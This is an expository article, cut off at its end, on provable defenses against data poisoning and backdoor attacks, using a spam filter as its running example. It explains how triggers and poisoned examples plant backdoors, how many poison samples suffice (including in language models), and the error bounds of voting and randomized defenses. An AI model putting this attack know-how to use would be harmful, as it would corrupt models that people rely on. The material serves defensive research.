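# Provable defenses against data poisoning when the defender sees the training data

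## What the attacker controls and what the defender sees

Data poisoning means adding, removing or changing training examples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. Developers often gather these examples from people they do not know, such as authors of web pages, users who give feedback and senders of email. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that learned to recognize computer worms, to 2006. Many of the defenses proposed since then are empirical, meaning that they appear to work in practice but a later attacker may break them. Theorists instead specify in advance what the attacker can do, then prove what a defender can guarantee against every attack of that kind.

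Suppose a company trains a spam filter on messages labeled "spam" or "not spam". An attacker adds a small mark, such as an invisible pixel or an odd character, to ordinary spam messages and slips them into the training set labeled "not spam". The filter learns to associate the mark with legitimate mail, so the attacker can then get most spam through by adding the same mark. Manoj and Blum (2021) use this example to introduce the problem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. The altered messages are the poison. The filter's learned tendency to pass marked spam is a backdoor, meaning behavior that appears only on inputs with a particular feature, and the mark is its trigger. If 50 of 10,000 training messages are the attacker's, the poisoned fraction, written η, is 0.5%.

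Manoj and Blum require that a trigger not change an input's true label. For example, spam with an invisible pixel added is still spam. Without this condition, the term "trigger" would be meaningless, because it would include replacing the advertisement with a normal letter to get the label "not spam".

### What the attacker wants

The backdoor is one of three attacker goals that matter here. A cruder goal is to make the model fail broadly. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a widely used filter that scores each message by the words in it. The attack messages contained a whole dictionary. Once SpamBayes had trained on them as spam, it counted everyday words as evidence of spam and classified legitimate mail as spam too. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, most users would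 have had no reason to keep the filter on. The attack messages really were spam, so the attack worked without any mislabeled data.

That 1% somewhat understates how much the attacker contributes, because dictionary messages are long. At 2% of the messages, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. The theory counts examples regardless of length, so η can be small even when the attacker supplies most of the text.

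A more discreet attacker wants the model to get one particular input wrong. Nelson and colleagues tested this as well, using the example of a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the spam folder. They added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, filled with words the contractor might expect in the bid. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the filter's verdict on 60% of the 20 emails they targeted. Theorists call this instance-targeted poisoning. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a setting where the attacker knows the test input before altering the training set and the learner does not. The attacker can therefore prepare a different poisoned set for every possible target, while the learner needs one procedure that withstands them all.

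An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the victim input later, and any message will do if the attacker can add the trigger to it. This takes some control over the inputs at test time as well as over the training data, and according to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need both. Manoj and Blum count such an attack as successful when the trained model gives the attacker's chosen label to nearly all triggered inputs of the other class. The attacker also wants the model to do well on clean data, because that keeps the backdoor hidden. Routine accuracy checks usually reveal broad failures but not a backdoor or a single misfiled bid.

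The attacker's knowledge is separate from what it controls. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) divides this knowledge into knowledge of the clean training data, of the model, and of the test inputs. Proofs tend to assume the attacker knows a lot about all three, because a guarantee against a well-informed attacker also covers one who knows less. However, some guarantees hold only if the attacker cannot predict the learner's random choices. A deterministic learner makes no random choices, so its guarantees don't need this assumption.

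### Learning from clean data

To measure the harm poisoning does, we need a standard for learning without it. Suppose the filter gives each message a score between 0 and 10 and flags everything above some cutoff. Each cutoff defines a function from messages to labels, and together these functions form a class called the thresholds. We assume for now that one cutoff, unknown to the learner, labels all mail correctly. A cutoff's error is the probability that it mislabels a new message from the same stream of mail.

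An obvious strategy, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), is to pick the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. With clean data, ERM finds a cutoff that makes no mistakes on the sample, somewhere between the highest-scoring legitimate message and the lowest-scoring spam. The true cutoff lies in the same gap, so the filter errs only on mail that scores between the two cutoffs.

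That error is at most ε if the sample includes at least one message from each of two strips of scores, one just above the true cutoff and one just below, each containing a share ε of all mail. One random message misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε, so n independent messages all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that they miss at least one of the two strips is therefore at most 2e^(−εn). To keep this chance of failure to at most δ, n = ln(2/δ)/ε messages are enough. For an error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, that is 106 messages.

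The argument did not depend on how scores are distributed or where the true cutoff lies. Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learnability requires the same generality. A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if for every ε and δ there is a sample size n at which some learner, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a function with error at most ε. The guarantee must hold for every distribution of inputs and every function in the class that could have produced the labels.

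Thresholds are easy to learn because they are inflexible. A threshold can label any single message either way, but given two messages with different scores, no threshold can label the lower one spam and the higher one legitimate. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, so thresholds have d = 1. If the filter used two scores and separated spam from the rest with a straight line, d would be 3, because lines can split the three points of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and then ERM learns it from a number of examples that grows roughly as d/ε. These results don't limit how long ERM takes to run. For rich classes it can require a brute-force search, so what a learner can achieve in principle and what it can achieve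 in feasible time are separate questions.

A problem is realizable if some function in the class labels all the clean data correctly. Often no such function exists. A few legitimate newsletters may score 9, for example, and then every cutoff mislabels some mail. Agnostic learning does not assume that a perfect function exists. It requires only that the learner's error be at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the error of the best function in the class. If the best cutoff mislabels 3% of mail, the learner should end up close to 3%. The required sample size then grows as d/ε² instead of d/ε. Poisoning can make the two settings hard for the learner to tell apart, since a realizable problem with some poison in it can yield a training set that no function in the class fits.

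### What the attacker may change

Most of the theory uses two models of contamination. In malicious noise, which Valiant proposed in 1985, the attacker gets control of each example in turn, independently with probability η, and may replace it with anything, with any label. Otherwise the learner gets a genuine example. In bounded contamination, the attacker first sees the entire clean sample, then chooses which examples to replace, up to a fraction η of them. The name comes from *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025); older papers call this model nasty noise.

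An example with ten messages shows the difference. The messages score 1 to 10, the true cutoff is 5.5, and η is 20%. In the malicious-noise column, the coins came up heads for the messages scoring 2 and 9.

| Clean sample | Malicious noise | Bounded contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1, not spam | 1, not spam | 1, not spam |
| 2, not spam | 6, not spam (poison) | 2, not spam |
| 3, not spam | 3, not spam | 3, not spam |
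| 4, not spam | 4, not spam | 4, not spam |
| 5, not spam | 5, not spam | 5, not spam |
| 6, spam | 6, spam | 6, not spam (poison) |
| 7, spam | 7, spam | 7, not spam (poison) |
| 8, spam | 8, spam | 8, spam |
| 9, spam | 7, not spam (poison) | 9, spam |
| 10, spam | 10, spam | 10, spam |

Under bounded contamination, the attacker has removed exactly the two messages that pinned down the cutoff, so a cutoff of 7.5 fits all ten examples. ERM will choose something close to it, and if mail is spread evenly over the scale, the filter now wrongly passes a fifth of all messages. Under malicious noise, the attacker has added the same two mislabeled messages, but the genuine messages scoring 6 and 7 are still there to contradict them. Cutoffs of 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 each make two mistakes, so ERM may or may not go wrong. The learner can at least tell that something is wrong, because the same score appears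 with both labels. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general terms. Malicious noise only adds bad examples to a clean random sample, so a contradictory pair reveals that one of its two members is the attacker's, whereas an attacker who chooses which examples to replace can remove that evidence.

Definitions in the literature differ slightly, which can matter when comparing theorems. Klivans and colleagues give the attacker a fixed budget, here two messages out of ten. Blanc and colleagues make the number random, as if each message had a 20% chance of being corrupted, so it averages two and is zero about 11% of the time. They also define a "strong" version of malicious noise in which the attacker sees the whole sample before writing the replacements, though the messages to be replaced are still chosen at random.

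Other models place tighter or different limits on the attacker. In label-only contamination, the attacker can flip labels but cannot change the messages. Blanc (2026) warns in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that some results measure error against the true labels and others against the corrupted ones, and that the two are not interchangeable. A company that wants spam caught cares about the true labels. Klivans and colleagues also study heavy contamination, in which the attacker cannot remove examples but can add so many that the clean ones become a minority. Manoj and Blum's backdoor attacker can also only add examples.

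The contamination model and the attacker's goal are independent choices. For instance, Hanneke and colleagues let the attacker replace up to a fraction η of the sample, as in bounded contamination, and choose the replacements knowing the target input.

### What the defender has in hand

A defender is in the best position when they hold the training data and train the model. They can delete suspicious examples, change the learning algorithm, or train many models on different parts of the data and compare them. If the attacker can influence the model only through poisoned examples, the defender's data contains everything the attacker did, even if nobody can tell which examples are poisoned.

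A defender may instead hold the data while someone else, such as a cloud provider, does the training. The model can then have a backdoor even if the data are clean. NIST lists control of the source code, including the random number generator, among an attacker's possible capabilities, and notes that whoever runs the training could also alter the model's architecture. *Truth Serum* (2022) also distinguishes between backdoors from poisoned data and backdoors from the supply chain. A proof about the data therefore guarantees little about the delivered model, unless the defender can check that it was produced by honest training on those data. The defender could regain control of training by retraining the model from scratch, but that would require a full training run.

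The defender with the least access has only the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who downloads a pretrained model is usually in this position. Some defenses for this case search for a small pattern that reliably flips the model's predictions, on the theory that such a pattern is probably a trigger. NIST notes that these methods assume the trigger sits at a fixed location in the poisoned examples, but an attacker can vary the location.

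### What a proof can guarantee

"Provable defense" covers at least four different guarantees, and it is easy to read one as another.

The oldest guarantee is low error. Whatever the attacker does within the contamination model, the trained function mislabels at most a stated share of clean inputs, with high probability. For a spam filter, this error is an average over ordinary mail. If ordinary mail never contains the trigger, the filter can pass every triggered message without increasing its error, so low error by itself does not rule out a backdoor.

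The guarantee that a prediction is unchanged applies to one input at a time. Along with each label, the learner issues a certificate, which is a number k such that replacing any k training examples would have left that prediction the same. Hanneke and colleagues stress that a stable prediction can still be wrong. A filter that labels every message "not spam" has perfectly stable predictions but is useless. They therefore also study the adversarial risk, the probability that, for a random test input, some permitted change to the training set produces a wrong label. Certificates also apply to inputs containing a trigger. If the attacker replaced no more than k examples, the poisoned model gives such an input the same label as a model trained on the clean data would have, though that label may be wrong.

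A filter that detects poison in the training set might come with a proof that it removes most of the bad examples and few of the good ones. Low error does not always require such accurate filtering. The algorithm of Klivans and colleagues can leave many poisoned examples in place, and they prove only that those examples do limited damage.

Trigger detection happens last, when the model is already in use. The defender accepts that the model may have a backdoor and tries to tell whether each incoming message would activate it. The poison can stay in the data and the backdoor in the model, as long as the defender detects the trigger in time. Trigger detection is also the only one of the four that a defender could in principle achieve without having trained the model or seen the data. Low error and certificates normally depend on control over training, and finding the poison requires access to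 the data set.

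## The least error any learner can guarantee on poisoned data

An attacker can sometimes make the training data look the same whichever of two functions is the true one. No learner can then tell the two apart, no matter how much data it has, so some error is unavoidable. The amount of error depends on η, on whether the attacker has a single target, and on whether the learner can make random choices. Running time doesn't affect these limits, so we can let the learner search through every function in the class.

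### Attackers who want high overall error

Suppose one newsletter, identical every time, makes up a share p of all mail, and the class contains two functions that differ only on the newsletter. Under malicious noise, the attacker can turn every example they control into a copy of the newsletter with the wrong label. These copies make up a share η of the training set, and the genuine copies, with the right label, make up (1 − η)p. If p = η/(1 − η), the two shares are equal, and the data look the same whether or not the newsletter is spam. A deterministic hypothesis gives every copy of the newsletter the same label. In one of the two cases that label is wrong, and the filter mislabels a share η/(1 − η) of all mail.

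Blanc and colleagues credit this bound to Michael Kearns and Ming Li (1993). ERM matches it because the true function is wrong only on the attacker's examples, a share η of the training set, so the function ERM picks is wrong on at most that share too. Even if all its mistakes fall on the genuine examples, a share 1 − η of the set, it mislabels at most η/(1 − η) of them. The genuine examples are a random sample of mail, so with enough data its error on new mail is at most η/(1 − η) + ε. For η = 10%, η/(1 − η) is about 11.1%.

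Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced bounded contamination in 2002 and showed that the limit for deterministic hypotheses under bounded contamination is 2η. The attacker can now pick out the newsletter's copies and relabel half of them. If the newsletter makes up 2η of all mail, the attacker can hide its true label by changing only η of the sample, and a filter that guesses the label wrong mislabels 2η of all mail.

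ERM again comes within ε of the limit, and Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, explain why each poisoned example can count twice toward its error. Suppose η is 20% and we have the same ten messages as before, scoring 1 to 10 with a true cutoff of 5.5. The attacker removes the two spam messages scoring 6 and 7 and adds two messages that score 9.5, labeled "not spam". The true cutoff now makes two mistakes, both on poison. A cutoff of 9.7 also makes two, on the genuine spam scoring 8 and 9, so ERM may choose it. But that cutoff also misclassifies the two removed messages, so on the original sample it makes four mistakes out of ten, which is 2η.

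### Randomized hypotheses

The newsletter argument gives a weaker lower bound on error if the filter can use a randomized hypothesis, which gives each input a probability of being spam and draws the label accordingly. Suppose the newsletter makes up 2η of all mail, and half its copies are labeled spam and half not spam. A filter that labels each copy by a fair coin flip is wrong on an average of η of all mail, whichever label is right. No hypothesis can do better in both cases, because its errors in the two cases always add up to 2η of all mail.

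Whether a learner could reach error η in general stayed open for more than two decades. The problem is hard because the learner doesn't know which function is true and can't be close to all of them at once. Blanc solved it with a learner that estimates, for each function c in the class, what share of the sample the attacker must have changed if c were the truth. The learner then looks for a single randomized hypothesis that disagrees with each c on at most that share of inputs, plus ε. For the true function, the estimated share is at most about η, because the attacker could change only that much of the sample. The hypothesis's error against the true function is therefore at most η + ε.

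For example, say the newsletter makes up 20% of all mail, and three quarters of its copies in the sample are labeled spam. If the newsletter really is spam, the attacker changed 5% of the sample, and if it isn't, the attacker changed 15%. A filter that calls it spam with probability 3/4 is wrong on 5% of all mail in the first case and 15% in the second, so its error equals the share of the sample the attacker changed.

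Blanc uses the minimax theorem from game theory to prove that one hypothesis can meet all the allowances, even with many inputs and many candidates. It is enough to show that for any weighting of the candidates, some hypothesis meets the allowances on average. The weighted majority vote of the candidates is such a hypothesis. For this to work, the estimates must count as evidence both labels that contradict c and inputs that appear in the sample more often than they should.

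A learner can use the second kind of evidence only if it knows what ordinary mail looks like. Otherwise the best possible error is 3η/2. Roughly, Blanc's proof of this lower bound uses two newsletters that each make up a share η of real mail. The attacker replaces nearly all copies of the first with mislabeled copies of the second, until the second's copies are split evenly between the two labels. The few remaining copies of the first get the wrong label, so it looks like any of many rare messages. The learner cannot find the first newsletter among them, which adds η to its error. It can only guess the second's label, which adds η/2.

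With a trustworthy sample of ordinary mail, the defender could tell that the first newsletter had gone missing. The sample needs no labels, but it must be larger than the training set, on the order of d/ε⁴ messages instead of d/ε². A defender with both the sample and the poisoned data can guarantee a third less error than one with only the poisoned data.

For η = 10%, and leaving out ε, the limits are:

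| Contamination | Deterministic hypotheses | Randomized hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 11.1% | half of η/(1 − η) = 5.6% |
| Bounded, ordinary inputs unknown | 2η = 20% | 3η/2 = 15% |
| Bounded, ordinary inputs known | 2η = 20% | η = 10% |
| Label-only | 2η = 20% | η = 10% |

The figures for randomized hypotheses assume that the filter flips its coins after the attacker has finished with the data. If the filter's designer fixed and published every coin flip before anyone chose the true function and the attack, the filter would in effect be deterministic and the 2η bound would apply again. The deterministic bounds also depend on a single input, like the newsletter, that is common enough to recur in the sample. Where no input is that common, Blanc shows that a learner can fix the coin flips once, when it builds the hypothesis, and get a deterministic hypothesis with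 nearly the same error as the randomized one. (Blanc's search for the η + ε hypothesis is exhaustive, though Klivans and colleagues have since found polynomial-time versions.)

### Attackers with a single target

All of these limits apply to the average error over ordinary mail. The contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the spam folder needs an error on only that message, and can use the whole budget to cause it.

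Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, found that every PAC learnable class remains learnable against such an attacker if the number of poisoned examples b grows more slowly than the sample size n, for example as √n. Their simplest learner picks √(n/b) training examples at random and trains only on those. Each has a b/n chance of being poisoned, so the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most √(b/n). With a million examples of which 100 are poisoned, the learner trains on 100 examples and has at most a 1% chance of including a poisoned one.

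That learner has to keep its random choices private, since an attacker who knew which 100 examples it would pick could replace them. For attackers who see the learner's randomness, Gao and colleagues split the data into parts, train a model on each part and let the models vote. They also show that if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small, learning to any desired accuracy is impossible in general, even for linear separators.

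Earlier work left open how much error an adversary can cause by poisoning a fixed share η of the training data. For realizable problems, Hanneke and colleagues found that the least error a learner can guarantee is Θ(dη), which means it lies between two constant multiples of dη, where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. The proofs of the upper and lower bounds are both short.

For the upper bound, the learner splits the training set into about 7ηn parts of 1/(7η) examples each, trains a model on each part, and labels new inputs by majority vote. The attacker can change ηn examples and so can spoil at most ηn parts, which is about a seventh of them, or a sixth after rounding. If fewer than a sixth of the models trained on clean data get an input wrong, then at most a third get it wrong after the attack, and the majority is still right. The attack can therefore succeed only on inputs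 that at least a sixth of the clean models get wrong. By Markov's inequality, the share of such inputs is at most six times the models' average error. A learner due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has an expected error of at most d/(k + 1) after training on k clean examples, which is at most 7dη for parts of this size, so the expected share of inputs on which the attack can succeed is at most 42dη.

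This argument holds even if the attacker knows the target, because the attacker can spoil the same number of parts whatever the target is. The learner is deterministic, so randomness doesn't affect the argument either. Larger parts would make each model more accurate but leave fewer models to outvote the spoiled ones. If η = 0.1% and there are a million examples, the attacker can change 1,000 of them, and the learner trains 7,000 models on about 143 examples each. With ten million examples, it would train 70,000 models on parts of the same size, so extra data doesn't lower the bound.

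The lower bound uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a spam filter might classify mail only by its sender and be able to label each of d senders as a spammer or not. One sender sends most of the mail, and each of the others sends a share of η/2. Each of these rare senders is independently a spammer with probability 1/2, so the filter can learn nothing about one of them from the rest.

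Suppose the target message comes from a rare sender, which happens with probability (d − 1)η/2. The training set contains ηn/2 messages from that sender on average, so at least half the time it contains no more than ηn, and the attacker can relabel them all. The attacker can then cause an error at will if the learner trusts those labels, while a learner that ignores them must guess and is wrong half the time. Multiplying these probabilities, with some slack, gives an error of at least dη/32, though the theorem caps this lower bound at 1%. Private randomness doesn't help the learner because the poisoned sample contains no reliable evidence about the sender.

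The example also shows where the factor d comes from. With a million messages, η = 0.1% and 100 rare senders, each rare sender has about 500 messages in the training set. The attacker can rewrite 1,000 messages, which is enough for any one rare sender but far too few for all 100. The rare senders account for 5% of mail, and the attacker can get at least half of those messages misfiled when each is the target of a separate attack, so the targeted error is at least 2.5%. An attacker without a target couldn't push ERM's error above 0.2% plus ε.

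### When no function in the class is perfect

In the agnostic setting, where even the best function has some error OPT, targeted poisoning does more damage. Suppose 10,000 users have marked the same newsletter as spam or not spam, and a filter predicts the next user's verdict by following the majority. If opinion is evenly split, any filter is wrong half the time on clean data, so OPT is 50%. But the number of spam verdicts will almost always be within 150 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next verdict can make the filter wrong nearly every time by changing about 150 verdicts, or 1.5% of the data, to tip the majority the wrong way.

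Hanneke and colleagues show that every deterministic learner has a weak point like this. As the share of users who call the newsletter spam rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts "spam" must do the same, or the learner would fail on unanimous data. This probability changes continuously, so at some share it equals one half. A theorem of Michel Talagrand's implies that near that share, an attacker can reverse the prediction on almost any sample by changing on the order of √n verdicts, up to logarithmic factors. The error is then close to 1 while OPT is at most 1/2, so the attacker has at least doubled the best error. Voting over parts still guarantees a deterministic learner an error of at most C·OPT plus a constant times dη, but C can't be less than 2, so the guarantee is useful only if OPT is small.

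Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomness would help. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that it does. With randomness, the best possible excess over OPT is √(dη), up to constant and logarithmic factors. In the newsletter example, the learner can pick about 1/η verdicts at random and follow their majority. If η is 1%, it picks 100 verdicts, and on average one is poisoned. One changed verdict can affect the result only when the vote is as close as possible. If opinion is evenly split, the probability of a 50–50 tie among 100 verdicts is about 8%. In general, the probability of such a close vote is on the order of √η.

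No learner can do much better. To have a low excess error on clean data, a learner must almost always predict "not spam" when the true share is √η below one half, and almost always "spam" when it is √η above. The probability that it predicts "spam" must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 over an interval of length 2√η. That interval contains about 1/√η steps of length 2η, so on at least one step the probability rises by on the order of √η. If the true share lies in the middle of that step, the attacker can make the data look as if they came from either end of it, whichever is worse for the target. With d separate newsletters, the attacker can use all the poison on the target's verdicts, which are only about 1/d of the data. The poisoned fraction there is about dη, so the excess error is on the order of √(dη). Collecting more data doesn't help in the long run, because for every learner there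 is one fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an excess of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

For general classes, small random samples are no longer stable enough, because changing a few examples in the sample could drastically alter the learned function. Chornomaz and colleagues instead pick a function at random, with probability proportional to exp(−tL), where L is its error on the training set. Replacing a fraction η of the examples changes each L by at most η, so no function's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2tη). A small t limits the attacker's influence, but a larger t favors accurate functions more strongly. In a class of m functions, the average L of the chosen function exceeds the lowest L by at most ln(m)/t. Setting t = √(ln(m)/η) makes both effects on the order of √(η ln m). For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random subsample,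 which probably contains no poison, to select a finite set of representative functions. The VC dimension d then replaces ln m, up to logarithmic factors.

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a randomized learner can avoid an error close to 1 even if the attacker sees its random bits. Their learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1 and predicts "spam" if r is below the probability of "spam" that the original randomized learner assigns to the input. An attacker who sees r can change the prediction only if r falls between the probability on the clean data and the most extreme probability that poisoning can produce. The chance of this equals the gain an attacker would have had without seeing r. The attacker may see r before poisoning the sample, but the proof requires the distribution of mail to be fixed before the learner draws r. Against a deterministic learner, the attacker can choose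 a distribution that exploits the learner's weak point and force an error close to 1.

### Small and large VC dimensions

These theorems are mainly about how error grows with d and η, and the constants leave a wide gap. For realizable problems under targeted poisoning, Hanneke and colleagues' bounds give:

| d | η | Least error on the worst distribution | Error guaranteed by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
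| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0003% | 0.42% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | none (over 100%) |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1% | none (over 100%) |

The guarantee is useful for a single cutoff, where d = 1. If one training message in 10,000 is poisoned, a targeted attack succeeds on at most 0.42% of mail. However, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 1,300, and the agnostic bounds are even looser. Chornomaz and colleagues' explicit upper bound is 36√(dη) times a logarithmic factor. This bound falls below 100% only when dη is less than about four millionths, which even with d = 1 means fewer than about four poisoned examples in a million.

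For common types of neural network, the VC dimension d grows at least about as fast as the number of weights, so a network with billions of weights has d in the billions. With d at one billion, voting gives a guarantee only if η is below one in 42 billion, so even one poisoned example among ten billion is too many. The limits for untargeted attacks don't contain d, but they hold only with enough data to make ε small. If that takes on the order of d/ε² examples, bringing ε down to 1% with d at one billion takes on the order of 10 trillion.

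The lower bound is for the worst distribution, one full of rare inputs with unrelated labels, so it doesn't show that large networks are easy to poison. Real data may tolerate much more poisoning. Gao and colleagues studied linear separators in d dimensions with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and found that learning succeeds exactly when the attacker's budget is small compared with n/√d. For d = 1 billion, η must then be well below 1 in 32,000, rather than below one in billions as in the worst case.

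Gao and colleagues also tested targeted attacks on real data, against nearest-neighbor classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. Methods that were more accurate on clean data, especially convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable, and two standard ways to reduce overfitting did not help. One possible explanation they offer is that models that memorize their training data are easier to mislead about a particular input.

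## When a model class has room for a backdoor

A model with low error on ordinary mail can still have a backdoor. Whether an attacker can plant one depends on what the functions in the learner's class can do on other inputs while still labeling ordinary mail correctly. Manoj and Blum measured this with a quantity called memorization capacity, and proved that in their framework a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity is at least one.

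### The attacker's task

Manoj and Blum describe a trigger by a patch function, which adds the trigger to an input. The patch must not change the true labels of ordinary inputs. If the true rule classifies messages by a weighted sum of word counts, inserting a word with weight zero is a valid patch, and so is any change too small to move a message across the rule's boundary.

The framework assumes that the problem is realizable, that each label applies to at least 2% of inputs, and that the learner uses ERM. The attacker knows the true function and the distribution of mail. They patch m random spam messages, label them "not spam", and add them to the training set.

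The attack must meet two conditions. First, some function in the class must fit all the clean and poisoned examples without error, so the defender can't detect the attack from the training error. Second, for any number of clean examples, ERM must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a function that lets through at least a fraction 1 − ε of triggered spam. With enough clean data, that function will also perform well on ordinary mail.

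The single-cutoff filter shows how this can happen. Suppose all legitimate mail scores below 4, all spam scores above 6, and the true cutoff is 5. The trigger lowers a spam message's score to between 5 and 6, so it is still spam by the true rule. After the attacker adds triggered messages labeled "not spam", ERM picks a cutoff between the highest-scoring poisoned message and the lowest-scoring ordinary spam. That cutoff makes no mistakes on ordinary mail and passes almost all triggered spam. If ordinary mail covered every score, ordinary spam scoring 5.5 would conflict with the poisoned labels, and no cutoff would fit all the training data.

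### Memorization capacity

The attack used a region of scores that the class could label either way without affecting ordinary mail. Memorization capacity counts such regions. Formally, it is the largest k for which there are k disjoint, nonempty sets of inputs that functions in the class can label in all 2^k ways, with one label per set, while each function agrees with the true function on ordinary inputs with probability 1. Ordinary inputs therefore fall in these sets with probability zero.

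The capacity is 1 in the cutoff example. A cutoff of 5.1 labels the scores from 5.2 to 5.8 as spam, and a cutoff of 5.9 labels them as legitimate. The capacity can't be 2, because the VC dimension of thresholds is 1.

The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension d. If we take one input from each of the k sets, the class can label these k inputs in every possible way, so k is at most d. While d depends only on the class, the capacity also depends on the true function and on where the data lie. A class with only one function has capacity 0. If all the data sit at a single point, the capacity can equal d.

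The capacity in Manoj and Blum's main theorem counts only sets of triggered inputs, because those are the sets the attacker can reach. If this capacity is at least 1, the attack works. By the definition of capacity, some function gives the attacker's label to all triggered spam and is right on ordinary mail, so a perfect fit to the training set exists. ERM may find a different perfect fit, but the poisoned examples are a random sample of triggered spam, so the usual guarantee for learning from clean data applies to them. A function that fits enough of them therefore gives the attacker's label to nearly all triggered spam. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

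For the converse, suppose an attack succeeds, and let p be the probability that an ordinary message looks like triggered spam. If p were above zero, a function that passes nearly all such messages would be wrong on nearly a share p of ordinary mail, so its error on ordinary mail couldn't be arbitrarily low. Hence p is zero. The backdoored function and the true function then agree on ordinary mail but give triggered spam opposite labels. The class can therefore label triggered spam either way, so its capacity is at least 1.

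This converse offers limited protection because it relies on unlimited clean data. If one ordinary message in ten million looks like triggered spam, a training set of a million clean messages has about a 90% chance of containing none. In that case no clean example conflicts with the poisoned ones, and the resulting backdoor raises the error rate on ordinary mail by at most one in ten million. A capacity of zero therefore rules out backdoors that add no errors on ordinary inputs, but not those that add too few to notice.

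### Three classes compared

Linear filters often have a lot of room for a backdoor. One such filter counts d features of a message, such as words and characters, and flags the message if a weighted sum of the counts is positive. The class of these filters has VC dimension d if the sum has no constant term. Suppose ordinary mail uses only s of the features, the true weights on the other d − s are zero, and the true score of an ordinary message lies between −B and B.

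Let the i-th trigger insert one copy of the i-th unused feature, and let tᵢ be the label the attacker wants, +1 for spam or −1 for not spam. The attacker's ideal filter keeps the true weights and gives the i-th unused feature a weight of 2B·tᵢ. The unused features are zero on ordinary mail, so its scores stay the same. The i-th trigger changes a message's score by 2B in the direction of tᵢ, which outweighs everything else in the message. If B = 5, a spam message with a score of 3 drops to −7 and gets through.

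The attacker can choose each tᵢ separately, so the capacity is at least d − s. A filter with 10,000 features, of which ordinary mail uses 9,000, has room for at least 1,000 separate backdoors. After a change of coordinates, the same argument works if the data lie in any s-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space, even if no feature is always zero.

The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are free. A random vector of length 1 has a component of length about √(s/d) inside the data's subspace, which is 0.01 if s is 100 and d is a million. Manoj and Blum show that when d is large enough compared with s, a random direction is a valid trigger with high probability. The small component inside the subspace must not move messages across the true boundary, so the required d grows as the margin (the distance from that boundary to the nearest data) shrinks.

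The capacity is zero if the data fill a convex body (a region without holes or dents) on both sides of the boundary, meaning that every small ball inside the body has positive probability. Two linear filters with different boundaries through the origin classify a wedge of the body differently, and ordinary inputs fall in that wedge with positive probability. Any linear filter that is right on ordinary data with probability 1 therefore has the true boundary and cannot contain a backdoor.

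But data that cover every possible input don't protect a more flexible class. Suppose the filter uses a single score, ordinary mail is spread evenly over the scale, and the class contains every function that switches between "spam" and "not spam" at most five times along it. The true rule switches once, at 5, which leaves four spare switches. Each exception takes two switches, one to enter and one to leave, so the spare switches can give any label to two exact scores, say 7.31 and 8.64. Ordinary mail has probability zero of getting either score, so the capacity is at least 2. In general, the capacity is at least half the number of spare switches, rounded down.

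### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the attacker needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the clean set. In the cutoff example, for at least 95% of triggered spam to pass, at least one poisoned message must score in the top 5% of triggered spam. By the same calculation as for clean data, 93 messages (ln(100)/0.05, rounded up) are enough for a 99% chance of this. That is 8.5% of the training set if there are 1,000 clean messages, and less than one in ten million if there are a billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on language models in which the attack's success also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set.

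Some other analyses give guarantees that weaken as η shrinks. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) bounds a model's error on triggered inputs by 1/η times its average error on the poisoned mixture, plus a term for how much clean data lies in the trigger's direction. The factor is 1/η because triggered inputs make up only a share η of the mixture, so the average error can be small even when the error on triggered inputs is large. With one poisoned example among n, the factor is n and the bound is usually useless. The paper leaves open when an attack can succeed with a vanishing η.

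Their second term also accounts for regions that ordinary data rarely reach, whereas memorization capacity counts only regions the data never reach. They find that if the data leave some direction completely unused, a trigger of any length in that direction works. If the data follow a normal distribution in every direction, no region is empty, but an attack still succeeds if the trigger is long enough. The best direction is the one in which the data vary least, and the required length there grows as √(ln n) for n training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a billion makes it only about 1.7 times as long, so a nearly empty region is almost as useful to an attacker as an empty one.

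Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough. One of their cases is a linear classifier whose weights w minimize

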